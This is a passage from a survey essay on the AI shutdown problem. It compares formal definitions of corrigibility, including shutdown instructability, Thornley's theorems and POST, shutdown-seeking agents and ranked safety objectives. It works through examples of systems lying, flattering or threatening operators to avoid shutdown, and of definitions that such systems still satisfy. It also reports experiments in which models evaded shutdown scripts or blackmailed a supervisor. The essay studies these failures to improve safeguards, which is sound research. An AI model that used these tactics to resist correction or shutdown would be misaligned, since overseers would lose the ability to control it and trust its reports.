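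The paper is inconsistent about the size of the bonus. Its formula sets the bonus at 1, which gives the system 4/3 when it is right about the operator and 0 when it is wrong. The −2/3 in the text requires a bonus close to zero, but with a bonus of 0.01 the system would manipulate her only if it were more than 99.5% sure of its model. The argument still works with a bonus in between. At 0.5, the system gets 1 if it is right and −1/3 if it is wrong, and it manipulates her if it is more than 75% sure.

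A contributor to the forum discussion *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* thinks that removing every error from a model of a person would require simulating a whole human mind, and leans towards systems that stay uncertain about which model is right. Uncertainty about what the person wants matters too. Carey and Everitt prove that a cautious, shutdown-aligned system must ensure vigilance and obey the requests it receives if three conditions hold. The system doesn't always shut down, its own choice settles whether shutdown happens, and it can't rule out that shutdown is better whenever the human has asked for it or has failed to be vigilant. The result doesn't apply to the decoding chatbot, because it works out exactly what the user wants from her reversed request.

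### If the human changes her mind

Another way to tell the two chatbots apart is to ask what would happen if the user wanted something different. Alexander Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible systems because such systems don't get in their way, a property he called non-obstruction. Michael Dennis then suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it. *Human Control* formalizes both suggestions. It represents each possible change of mind as a new utility function and a new way of deciding when to ask for shutdown. A system is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after any of them, the human does at least as well with the system as she would if it shut down.

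Suppose the chatbot's user comes to care only about whether it does as she asks. She now gets 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The decoding chatbot always does the opposite, so she gets −1. A chatbot that always shut down would do as she asks half the time by accident, giving her an average of 0. Because the decoding chatbot leaves her worse off than that, it obstructs her. The honest chatbot gives her 1, even though nobody has told it that her values have changed.

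Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of mind that preserves vigilance. The first direction, that such a system is non-obstructive, follows from the argument that showed such systems to be beneficial. To prove the converse, they take a system that sometimes disobeys or lets vigilance lapse, and construct a utility function that makes those occasions disastrous. If a lapse happens once in a thousand cases, a loss of a million in that case outweighs any ordinary benefit. This is why the definition requires vigilance with probability 1.

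People object to manipulation partly because the user can get the same result whatever she wants, and the theorem captures this without having to define manipulation. But it covers only changes of mind that leave her vigilant. Carey and Everitt note that someone with new preferences might pay the system less attention. The guarantee would not cover a person who grew fond of an assistant and stopped checking it. Non-obstruction also doesn't require caution, so a system that has made itself indispensable can satisfy it.

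### How much of the clause comes back

Carey and Everitt compare their definition with the four conditions from 2015. Obedience covers helping with shutdown, but not with changes to the system's goals. Because S = 0 means sub-agents have stopped as well, the system must also keep the path from request to shutdown working and avoid building anything that would ignore the command.

They describe the relation to the anti-manipulation clause as more subtle. They write that the main danger in a shutdown setting is that a powerful system will threaten or deceive people, or withhold information, to avoid being switched off, but hold that a cautious system that ensures vigilance can't influence people in these ways.

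This claim is stronger than the definition supports. Suppose a system has a serious fault half the time and can detect it. The system is worth 10 to its operator when sound, −20 when faulty and 0 when shut down. If it reports its condition truthfully, she shuts it down when it is faulty, and her expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it always reports that it is sound, she learns nothing from the report, and the expected value of running it is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. A vigilant operator would therefore ask for shutdown every time. If she believes the false report and lets the system run, it has failed to ensure vigilance in the sense Carey and Everitt intended.

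But if a faulty system lowers her utility by only 6, running the system without knowing whether it is faulty has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. That is more than shutdown gives her, so she counts as vigilant even though she never asks. The system has lied to avoid shutdown and reduced her expected utility from 5 to 2, yet it still meets all three conditions. Vigilance depends on what she knows, so a system can lower the standard by keeping her ignorant, as long as she doesn't lose on average.

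A system that makes threats can similarly satisfy caution, because caution also depends on the total. For example, a system might have already done work worth 8 to its operator. It will do harm worth 2 if it continues, and it threatens harm worth 5 if she stops it. She ends up with 6 if she lets it run and 3 if she stops it, so she needn't ask it to stop. Caution is satisfied because shutdown would still leave her above zero. Without the threat, she would have stopped it and kept the full 8.

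Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition allows this kind of trade when the influence isn't aimed at avoiding shutdown. A shutdown-instructable system may influence a person's mood, preferences, or instructions about other matters, as long as it also does enough good. Their example is a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It might even manipulate a person into being vigilant, perhaps by frightening her into checking it constantly.

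The 2023 definition therefore limits the total harm manipulation can do, whereas the 2015 clause forbids manipulation itself, even by a system that cures diseases. The limit is still worth having, because utility indifference and causal indifference set none. Both let the agent write the flattering report however much harm the unnoticed faults do. Under the 2023 definition, the same agent fails if the report's details would have shown her that she should stop it.

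### Judging what a system does or what it attempts

The clause says that a system must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive. The definition in *Human Control* depends on the system's behaviour and its consequences, so a system can meet either standard and fail the other. A system whose operator sees through all its lies breaks the clause but may satisfy the definition. A system that sends its operator more reports than she can read, only to be thorough, does not break the clause. But if she stops reading and misses evidence that she should stop the system, it has failed to ensure her vigilance, as the definition requires.

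Carey and Everitt prefer behaviour mainly because it is easier to test. A tester needn't look inside the system or assume that it maximises a utility function. But the result depends on the human as well as the system. A system may be shutdown instructable with an experienced engineer but not with a new customer, so a test has to use the people who will actually supervise it. The definition also covers the system's whole policy, including anything it would do later, while a tester can observe only what it has done so far and can't see a treacherous turn before it happens.

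A direct formal version of the clause would need a definition of intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) develops one in the same kind of causal model. In one example, a recommender can offer a viewer comedy, drama or something addictive. Good programmes and addictive ones can both keep her watching, so her watching doesn't reveal what the recommender intended. The paper covers agents that make a single decision and leaves longer sequences to future work. A shutdown problem has two decisions, one before the request and one after it, so the definition would need extending to express the clause.

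Other writers have looked for a definition between behaviour and intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes one on which a system manipulates if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human" intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" let an observer infer the aim from a pattern of behaviour, without claiming that the system plans as a person does. The covertness requirement is less secure. The same paper describes problems with tying manipulation too closely to covertness, and threats are hardly ever covert.

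*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) keeps a reference to intent, defining harmful manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. This differs from vigilance, which depends on whether the operator asks for shutdown whenever she should. An operator frightened into constant checking is vigilant, but the system has made her so by circumventing her reasoning. An operator can also reason well from the information she has and still miss a shutdown that the definition of vigilance requires, because she has misjudged what the system will do next.

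### The human's true utility

The main difficulty with the definition is that vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility function, which the designers don't have. This affects the one algorithm that Carey and Everitt prove will always choose a policy with shutdown instructability if one is available. The algorithm picks the policy that earns the most reward among those that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. To apply it directly, designers would need both U and an accurate model of the world. Anyone who had U could build a system to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown request.

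Using an estimate of U brings back the problem that corrigibility was supposed to solve. Suppose the designers' estimate leaves out an operator's concern for her privacy. A system that sold her data would count as beneficial under that estimate, and she would count as vigilant even if she never objected. If she did object, an obedient system would stop. But the definition allows a system to talk someone out of a request she doesn't need to make, and under this estimate her objection would be unnecessary. Like the shared payoff in the off-switch game, this protection would fail where the designers had made a mistake.

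Carey and Everitt concede that an algorithm that takes U as an input isn't a satisfactory solution. They reply that designers can use methods that don't need all of U, with the definition as the standard those methods must meet. For vigilance, they suggest having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, training a system to explain the consequences of its proposals, and using indifference methods to discourage lying and interpretability tools to detect it. For caution, they suggest training penalties that favour small or reversible effects. They expect some of these methods to fall short, since vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement, and leave it to later work to determine which come close enough.

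The reply is convincing when the definition is used as a standard, but less convincing when it is used as a guide to building systems. In an experiment, the researchers can decide what is good for the participant and then count how often she lets a harmful system run. Outside the laboratory, nobody can check such a count without already knowing what the person should have asked for.

One alternative is to check whether people are able to judge, without first settling what the right judgment would be. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to affect the system or its results, access to the relevant knowledge, control over her own conduct, and suitable intentions. Obedience corresponds roughly to the first condition. The other three split vigilance into parts that might fail in different ways. A system might mislead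 its overseer, weaken her self-control or change what she wants to achieve. An organisation could examine each of these without a formula for her utility, although deciding which intentions are suitable still involves a value judgment.

Obedience avoids the problem of values but requires a definition of shutdown. Carey and Everitt point out that switching a system off may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and useless if it has passed its work to other agents. They write that the system would ideally stop influencing the world and hand back control responsibly.

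### Later uses of the definition

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, call shutdown instructability a "stronger and more nuanced" idea than their own definition of not resisting shutdown. They ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also shut down in a slightly different one. In their model, shutting down means entering a state that the agent can't leave. They prove that, for agents that perform their task almost optimally, a small enough change to the environment adds at most about one step to the expected time before shutdown. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by moving to a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which it can return. The model doesn't include a human observer, who might well mistake that state for shutdown.

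Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't include obedience or vigilance. It lets an agent resist for a while, including by inappropriately influencing the decision to shut it down, provided it shuts down in the end. Unlike *Human Control*, their definition guarantees that the agent will eventually stop under changed conditions, but it doesn't limit what the agent does to people's judgment before then.

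*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates obedience, vigilance and caution for the off-switch game with hidden information. It proves that the five desiderata don't guarantee a good result for the human. In a single round, a system can satisfy the four that apply and still do her net harm, since the result of deferring to her depends on how well she decides. A system can also benefit her while violating some of them. To show that its own design benefits the human, the paper relies on Carey and Everitt's result that shutdown-instructable systems are beneficial.

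Carey and Everitt require the system to ensure that the human is vigilant, whereas this proof assumes that she is. The paper criticises the earlier framework for needing an explicit account of the human's utility, and assuming vigilance spares the designers from writing one. But the human must still ask for shutdown whenever letting the system act would be worse for her than stopping it, given what she has seen and what the system has told her. If she doesn't, the proof no longer shows that the system benefits her, even if the system has met all its requirements.

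## The shutdown problem in philosophy since 2024

Carey and Everitt made the human's judgment part of their definition. A year later, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *The shutdown problem* (2024), stated a problem that mentions only the button. Decision theorists usually study how people choose, or how a rational agent would choose. Thornley suggests that they also work out how we want artificial agents to choose, beginning with the design of an agent that:

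1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button;
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause a press;
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thornley writes in a footnote that being shutdownable in this sense differs slightly from being corrigible in the 2015 sense. Corrigibility also requires an agent to repair the shutdown button, let people modify its architecture, and continue to do so as it modifies itself and creates sub-agents. Together with shutdown itself, these requirements cover the first, third and fourth of the 2015 conditions, but not the second, which prohibits manipulation.

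Thornley probably regarded manipulation as one way of preventing people from pressing the shutdown button, which the second requirement already forbids. Thornley's list of things a powerful agent might do to stay on includes hiding its behaviour, making promises or threats, and using misleading arguments to dissuade people from pressing the button. The paper therefore covers manipulation only while people are deciding whether to press it. An agent that misled its programmers about anything else could meet all three requirements.

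### Leave, Prevent or Cause

Thornley's First Theorem concerns an agent in a "shutdown-influencing state", where it has three options:

- Leave the button alone, in which case the agent thinks the chance of a press is g.
- Prevent, or try to prevent a press, which lowers the chance to f.
- Cause, or try to cause a press, which raises the chance to h.

If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise it carries on. The agent's choice affects only whether it shuts down or carries on.

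According to the theorem, an agent that prefers carrying on will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers shutting down will reliably choose Cause. For example, if f is 0.1 and g is 0.5, Prevent gives the agent a 90% chance of carrying on and Leave gives it 50%, so an agent that prefers carrying on chooses Prevent. This argument uses only the order of the agent's preferences, not the utilities that the 2015 theorems relied on, so it also applies to some agents that don't maximise expected utility.

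The proof needs six conditions. Five are fairly mild. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of whatever it prefers. The sixth, which Thornley calls Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, requires the agent to be indifferent between two sequences of events that differ only in which of the three options it chose. Suppose the agent could either cut the button's wire or threaten to publish its operator's private letters, and either would lower the chance of a press to 0.1. Both count as Prevent, and the agent doesn't care which it used. A threatened operator would presumably behave differently afterwards, but the setting excludes such after-effects.

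The condition's name refers to manipulating the button rather than the programmers, as in the 2015 clause, so the meaning of "manipulate" had changed.

There is a good case for this change, because it lets Thornley prove the theorem without defining manipulation. The model also covers every way of affecting whether the button is pressed. A tactic nobody has imagined yet counts as Prevent if it lowers the chance of a press, whereas a list of forbidden tactics would not include it.

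The disadvantage is that some honest acts count as Prevent too. Thornley describes Prevent as challenging human control over the button. A truthful report of a repair doesn't do that, but it can still count as Prevent because the proof uses only the probabilities. The model can also fail to account for manipulation that has already happened. Thornley says that an agent choosing Leave gives people total control over the button, whatever the value of g. Suppose an agent flatters its operator for a month, which lowers g from 0.5 to 0.1. If it then chooses Leave, she still counts as fully in control under the model.

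### Why a useful agent would care about the button

The First Theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about shutting down. The Second Theorem suggests that such an agent would be hard to make useful. Thornley imagines one whose job is to discover facts. It runs for a short or a long time, and either way discovers between zero and five facts. To be useful, it should prefer discovering more facts when comparing runs of the same length.

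Suppose the agent values three facts in a short run as much as three in a long run. Since it prefers four facts to three, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. Each short run can therefore have the same value as at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent has a preference in at least 30 of them. Each preference could give it a reason to influence the button.

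The Third Theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to stay on. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and considers running tomorrow without discovering anything no better than being off. It then prefers discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 facts today and shutting down, so it would give up all of today's facts to stay on. A more patient agent would give up more, and agents generally need patience to be useful.

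One response is to train the agent to dislike influencing the button, which would violate the sixth condition. Thornley thinks this can be at most part of the solution. The problem, as in the 2015 argument against penalising deception, is that the agent could use tactics its designers didn't foresee. An agent trained not to block people's way to the button might still mislead them or build a decoy button, and Thornley sees "no simple formula" for deciding whether an act is button manipulation. Even a general aversion to influencing the button might be too weak if the agent later saw a chance to gain far more than it could in training.

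The First Theorem doesn't need a definition of manipulation because it starts from what the agent prefers. This advantage is limited because, without a formula, anyone who tries to train manipulation away has to recognise it in all its forms.

Thorstad questions the sixth condition itself. His dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it than leave it, but when told to drop it, he prefers to obey and does. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything. A request would change the agent's beliefs, since people who ask for a shutdown may have seen a danger. It would also matter to an agent that cares about people's wishes, because preventing them from pressing the shutdown button would now mean defying them. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what we want. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always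 do what he wants either, but would not seriously harm him, and that Thornley's point falls well short of showing that agents would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

The reply works best once someone has made the request. A dog that drops things on command might still learn to turn away when it picks something up. Similarly, an agent that obeys requests might try to keep people from making them, unless it also cares about what they would ask for if they knew what it was doing.

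### Incomplete preferences

The Second and Third Theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping this assumption. People's preferences often seem incomplete. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm raises its offer by a hundred pounds. If they had valued the two careers exactly equally, the raise would have made them prefer law.

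Thornley wants agents to have a gap of this kind between any two futures in which they shut down at different times, and ordinary preferences between futures in which they shut down at the same time. This is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

Real agents seldom choose exactly when they will shut down, and instead choose between actions that make an early or late shutdown more likely. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give something up to shift the odds between outcomes if it has no preference among them. For example, if a spinning wheel picks a customer's ice cream and the customer is happy with any flavour, they won't pay the server a dollar to bias the spin. Applied to shutdown, this gives a property called Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives something up to change the chances of shutting down at one time or another.

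Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and can resist shutdown at a cost of one paperclip.

| Choice | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

An expected-utility maximiser resists shutdown, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent ignores its influence on the timing and compares the choices for each timing separately. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, by 1 to 0 and by 3 to 2, so the neutral agent allows it.

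The proposal applies equally whether the agent loses the paperclip by cutting a wire or by composing a threat. It therefore restrains manipulation of people when the purpose is to avoid shutdown, without defining manipulation. The weak point is again the lie that takes no more resources than the truth. Thornley expects resistance almost always to use up some time, energy or computing power, and adds that training can increase what the agent loses by resisting. Even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting would count as such a loss. The kind of training that Thornley thought inadequate alone is therefore useful here, since an aversion to lying need not be strong if the agent has no motive to weigh against it.

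A neutral agent can still gain by arranging in advance when people will shut it down. In an example adapted from the 2015 coin toss, people are likely to stop the agent just when it is about to make $3. The agent builds a robot to hold them off on those occasions only, because this raises its expected earnings given a late shutdown from $2.50 to about $3.33. Thornley replies that the agent must be able to bind itself, or something it controls, in advance, and that this usually requires giving something up. But the agent might achieve the same thing in a single conversation, by persuading an operator never to interrupt a profitable run.

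Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested a way to train agents for POST in *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026). Their reward for completing a task shrinks each time the agent repeats a run length, so the agent learns to vary the length while doing well at each one. They trained two small language models this way and tested them on 500 new prompts, where a model could give up some of its score to make a later shutdown more likely. The average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for the other.

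In an earlier version of the experiment, the prompts stated that the model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced how often the model chose to do this from 91% to 47%. That is encouraging for so little training, but 47% is still high. The overseer existed only in a written scenario, so the test didn't show what the model would say to a real one.

### Manipulation that has nothing to do with shutdown

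The flattering report from the discussion of indifference methods tests how much POST can prevent. That report was worth 12 to the agent, and a plain one was worth 10. If the difference is the same whenever the agent shuts down, the flattering report is better for every possible time of shutdown. Neutrality then requires the agent to give the flattering report.

Thornley gives an example with the same structure, in which an agent cares only about its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 legally, with a 1% chance of shutting down before it makes another $100, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of shutting down before it makes the $100. The user can expect about $100 from honest work and $3 from theft. But a neutral agent steals, because $2 is better than $1 if it shuts down early, and $102 is better than $101 if it shuts down late.

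The result is the same if the agent frightens customers into buying instead of stealing. The prospect of shutdown doesn't deter a neutral agent, whereas an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would work honestly if it expected people to catch it. POST can therefore make some manipulation more likely. Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off for not having paid. Thorstad's main complaint is that an agent that ignores the value of running for longer will often achieve less.

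Thornley answers that every method short of full alignment will sometimes let agents do things we dislike, but this agent at least lets people shut it down, so they can retrain it. If they teach it to care about avoiding illegal acts, so that the theft is worth 0 instead of 2, it works honestly. On this view, designers must get POST right the first time but can have as many attempts as they like at everything else.

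This is a good answer for theft, which people in the example nearly always discover. It is less convincing for flattery, because the flattery has impaired the judgment of the operator who ought to notice the problem. A commenter on the forum version of *Towards shutdownable agents* points out that such agents won't give anything up to act covertly if the only benefit is to avoid an early shutdown. An agent that frightened customers might therefore do it openly. But flattery earns the better rating only if the operator doesn't recognise it, so the agent has a reason to disguise it that is unrelated to shutdown.

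Thornley also considers accidental resistance, such as an agent building a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. Flattery can also accidentally impair an operator's judgment, but extra buttons won't help if the same operator decides when to press them all. A closer equivalent to Thornley's remedy would be several overseers who don't all rely on the same report.

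A further difficulty is that POST, unlike the anti-manipulation clause, doesn't forbid an agent from lying to avoid corrections other than shutdown. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. A car could disable a neutral robot without changing when that signal arrives, so the robot has a reason to take care crossing the road. It would want to avoid other kinds of interference for the same reason. Suppose an agent's operator is considering cutting off its access to customers' accounts, which would halve its earnings however long it ran. The agent would gain by talking her out of it, and would lie if that worked better.

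Designers could also give the agent a preference for honesty. POST allows almost any preferences between futures of the same length, and in practice excludes only preferences for resisting shutdown for its own sake. The proposal is compatible with the clause, but someone would still have to express the clause as a preference the agent could learn.

### An AI that wants to shut down

In Thornley's problem the agent must not cause the shutdown button to be pressed, but in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose an agent whose only final goal is to shut down. People would get useful work from it by putting obstacles in its way and removing them in return for completed tasks. They might lock the button in a safe that the agent could open only by breaking its codes. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of using the skill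 against people, so the goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

The main objection is that such a system would manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson present this as a dilemma. The system is unsafe if the manipulation harms people, and useless if they keep giving in and switching it off. In their example, a system meant to produce cute pictures of animals starts producing disturbing ones so that its users will turn it off.

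Goldstein and Robinson reply that this shows only that the designers have chosen the wrong obstacles. The system ends up off, so the designers can adjust its environment and try again. They might respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, leaving the system almost off but with too little computing power to keep manipulating anyone. Misbehaving would then be a worse route to its goal than doing the work. For the objection to be decisive, critics would have to show that no suitable environment is possible. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that this would be easy, though they are less sure about superintelligent systems.

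I think they are right that this kind of manipulation is easier to correct than the kind that keeps a system running. It succeeds only when someone presses the shutdown button, and that person can then ask what led them to press it. A lie that stops someone from pressing it might go unnoticed for years. But people can learn from a failure only if they survive it without serious harm. Disturbing pictures do little harm, but a system that found its users hard to shock might try something much worse.

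Goldstein and Robinson grant that utility indifference has the advantage of avoiding manipulation of people into pressing the button, though an indifferent agent would still write the flattering report. They also concede that a shutdown-seeking system might resist attempts to remove its goal. It would then have a reason to deceive programmers who planned to change it, and doing so would breach the anti-manipulation clause. They accept this because they see their proposal as a route to safety that doesn't require corrigibility.

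### From a button to a request

In 2026, Thorstad replaces the button with a request. The agent must shut down when someone asks it to, must not try to prevent such requests, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad applies these requirements only in specified circumstances, and is mainly interested in those where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

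This version includes a human in the problem again, because a person makes the request, although Thorstad quotes the anti-manipulation clause but sets it aside. A system that deceived its overseers to keep them from requesting shutdown would violate the second requirement. In the version about catastrophe, however, the requirement doesn't cover deception about smaller matters.

Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, which lets an agent warn its overseers of a real danger. But it also lets an agent frighten them with an invented one, as critics fear shutdown-seeking AI might do. A rule based only on whether the agent made a shutdown request more likely must forbid both acts or allow both. The anti-manipulation clause forbids inventing a danger but permits an honest warning.

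Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also work with an instruction to shut down. They keep Thornley's three requirements and propose giving the instruction strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for evading it. This would solve the problem of an aversion that is too weak.

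In their account, what the human prefers depends on what she says. If she says "shut down", she prefers shutdown, and if she says "don't shut down", she prefers the system to stay on. This makes it hard to say what is wrong with a system that lies to get her to say "don't shut down", because it then does what she is taken to prefer. Benavoli and colleagues discuss lying by the human in their version of the off-switch game, and show that she has no incentive to send the robot false messages. The robot can let her decide but sends her no messages, so it has no opportunity to lie.

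### A script and a supervisor

Only one of the two experiments that Thorstad reviews included a person whom the model could try to influence. In the other, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, only a shutdown script could keep the models from continuing to the remaining mathematics problems. Benavoli and colleagues report that some models rewrote or circumvented the shutdown instruction, which they could do without deceiving or persuading anybody.

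Resistance depended heavily on how the instruction to allow shutdown was worded. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply, Grok 4 resisted the most. It still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but only 2% of the time when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Most models also resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd, because models are supposed to give the system prompt more weight.

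The Google DeepMind team that traced the resistance to unclear instructions also told three models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and the resistance disappeared. A model determined to survive would have had more reason to resist after hearing this, so the result is evidence against a general drive for self-preservation, at least in those models and on that task. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved no significant harm and only one kind of task, and takes most of the results from models other than Grok 4 as evidence against widespread resistance.

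In the blackmail experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Claude 4 could threaten a supervisor. Thorstad reports that it did, but not how often.

Evading the script and threatening the supervisor both count as Prevent in Thornley's terms, but they break different conditions among the four. Evading the script breaks the first, on tolerating shutdown, while the threat breaks the second if coercion counts as manipulation, as it does for Arbital. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the other. A model that threatened its supervisor but stopped as soon as a script ran would score perfectly on the test by Schlatter and colleagues. The remedies may also differ. Clearer instructions largely stopped models from evading the script, but a clearer shutdown command would not have prevented the threat, because the model made it before any command, to stop anyone from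 giving one.

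## A 2025 proposal that makes honesty a separate, higher-ranked goal

Thornley's proposal lets designers add a preference for honesty but doesn't include one. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, includes one in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* and ranks it above the agent's task. The paper defines corrigibility by the five shutdown-button desiderata and leaves out the four conditions stated in prose. Nayebi writes that utility indifference and safe interruptibility remove some incentives concerning shutdown but "fail to ensure honesty or inheritance", where inheritance means that sub-agents accept shutdown too.

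### Five objectives in order

The setting is the off-switch game with hidden information, except that the assistant can also send the human a message. Nayebi scores the assistant on five objectives, listed here from the highest priority to the lowest:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: 0 if the move leaves the off switch working as well as before, and as low as −1 if it doesn't.
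3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message is true, −1 if any message is false.
4. Low impact: 0 if the move leaves a chosen set of other goals as achievable as before, and as low as −1 if it changes them.
5. The task: the value of the result, which must lie between −B and B.

Nayebi keeps the objectives separate because of an impossibility result. Suppose an agent can rewire itself to receive more than twice the largest reward it could ordinarily earn, forever. If it maximises the sum of its rewards over time, it will rewire itself whatever its makers wanted. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five desiderata in every environment of this kind, and criticises common training methods for merging all their aims into one score.

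### Ranking compared with adding up

Suppose an assistant needs its operator's approval for an action. A true message earns it an average task reward of 2, because the operator often refuses, while a false message earns it 10.

| Message | Truthfulness | Task reward | Plain sum | Sum with truthfulness multiplied by 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +1 | 2 | 3 | 62 |
| False | −1 | 10 | 9 | −50 |

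An assistant that adds the two scores sends the false message. One that ranks them compares truthfulness first and uses the task score only to break a tie, so it would send the true message even if the false one scored 1,000 on the task.

Nayebi's formula is nevertheless a sum, with weights α1 to α5 chosen so that it behaves like a ranking. The weights must decrease from first to last and satisfy

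α1 > α3 + α4/2 + B × α5

α3 > α4/2 + B × α5

α4 > 2B × α5 / c,

where c is the size of the smallest low-impact penalty above zero. If B is 10 and c is 0.5, weights of 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1 will do. A lie then loses 120, and the most it could gain on the two lower objectives is 50 + 20 = 70.

The weighting works only because the task reward has a cap. If the false message in the table could earn 1,000, the weighted sum would be 940 for lying and 62 for telling the truth. The strict priority that Benavoli and colleagues give to a shutdown instruction works without a cap. The weights also fail if low-impact penalties can be arbitrarily small, so the published version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* suggests rounding them up to fixed steps.

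### The single-round theorem

Theorem 1 states that, with suitable weights, an assistant that maximises the total always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and minimises its impact. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can. The theorem assumes that the assistant has exactly these objectives and optimises them perfectly.

The theorem assumes almost nothing about the human. The robot in the original off-switch game bypasses a human whose judgment is poor enough, but this assistant defers to any human. This makes its deference much more robust, but it also means the theorem would still hold if the assistant had worn down the operator's judgment. In one of Nayebi's examples, an act is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves whatever the assistant proposes. The assistant meets every requirement that applies in a single round,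 and the result is −2.

Theorem 2 allows for mistakes. Training might give the assistant a slightly wrong version of the objectives (model error), or the assistant might fall short of the best policy (control error). Then

chance of failure ≤ (control error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3),

where failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or having an avoidable impact. The three Δs are safety margins that come from the weights. In the example they are 10 for waiting, 50 for truthfulness and 5 for low impact. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of any failure is at most 0.05 × 0.32 = 1.6%, and the chance of a lie is at most 0.1%.

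The abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, which is a kind of average, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error over all possible histories. A learned truthfulness score could be accurate on average but badly wrong about one rare kind of lie. Such a score would fit the abstract's description but violate the theorem's assumption, and an assistant looking for a higher score might find that kind of lie.

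### Many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the result to a series of rounds in which the assistant can create sub-agents that inherit its objectives. With no errors, it never fails. With errors, the limit on the chance of failure over T rounds includes the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1),

where γ, the discount factor, says how much the assistant values a reward one round later compared with the same reward now. The limit is proportional to the error, but the multiplier can grow very fast. If γ is 1/20, it is 421 for three rounds and 168,421 for five.

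A more patient assistant would have a smaller multiplier, but then later rewards might make it worthwhile to break a rule now. The proof therefore requires each margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with B counted in the last one. This is possible only if γ is below 1/9, because the low-impact margin is always smaller than α4 and the sum is more than four times α4. Nayebi puts the limit too high in the appendix, at 1/3 at best, and writes that designers must otherwise clip the rewards. Without clipping, the theorem covers only very short-sighted agents.

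The model also includes a meter that runs from 0 to 1 as people gradually lose control. It could represent an operator who slowly stops checking, if the designers knew which of the assistant's moves had that effect and how strongly. If the assistant commits no failures, the chance that the meter ever passes λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T). When λ is one half and T is ten rounds, that limit is about 98.8%, too high to be reassuring. The guarantee that people benefit overall is even weaker. It requires the worst expected task value in any safe round to be at least B, the highest value possible, and when the two are equal the formula allows no error.

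Nayebi's definition of corrigibility over many rounds has four clauses, which cover shutdown, interference with the shutdown button, sub-agents and the task. None of them covers honesty, although the theorem counts a lie as a failure. For the single-round theorem, Nayebi says truthfulness supports the third desideratum because it stops the assistant from persuading someone to press the button for false reasons. Honesty is therefore a separate goal in the design, but its role in defining corrigibility still depends on how it affects the use of the button.

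### Three tests of the definition of truthfulness

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses a formal language whose sentences describe the state of the world and what the assistant has observed. A message is true if it fits both. In each case below, an assistant passed an audit on Monday and exceeded one of its limits on Tuesday.

| What the assistant tells its operator | Is every sentence true? | Does the truthfulness objective forbid it? |
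|---|---|---|
| That it has stayed within its limits all week | No | Yes |
| That it passed Monday's audit, with no mention of Tuesday | Yes | No |
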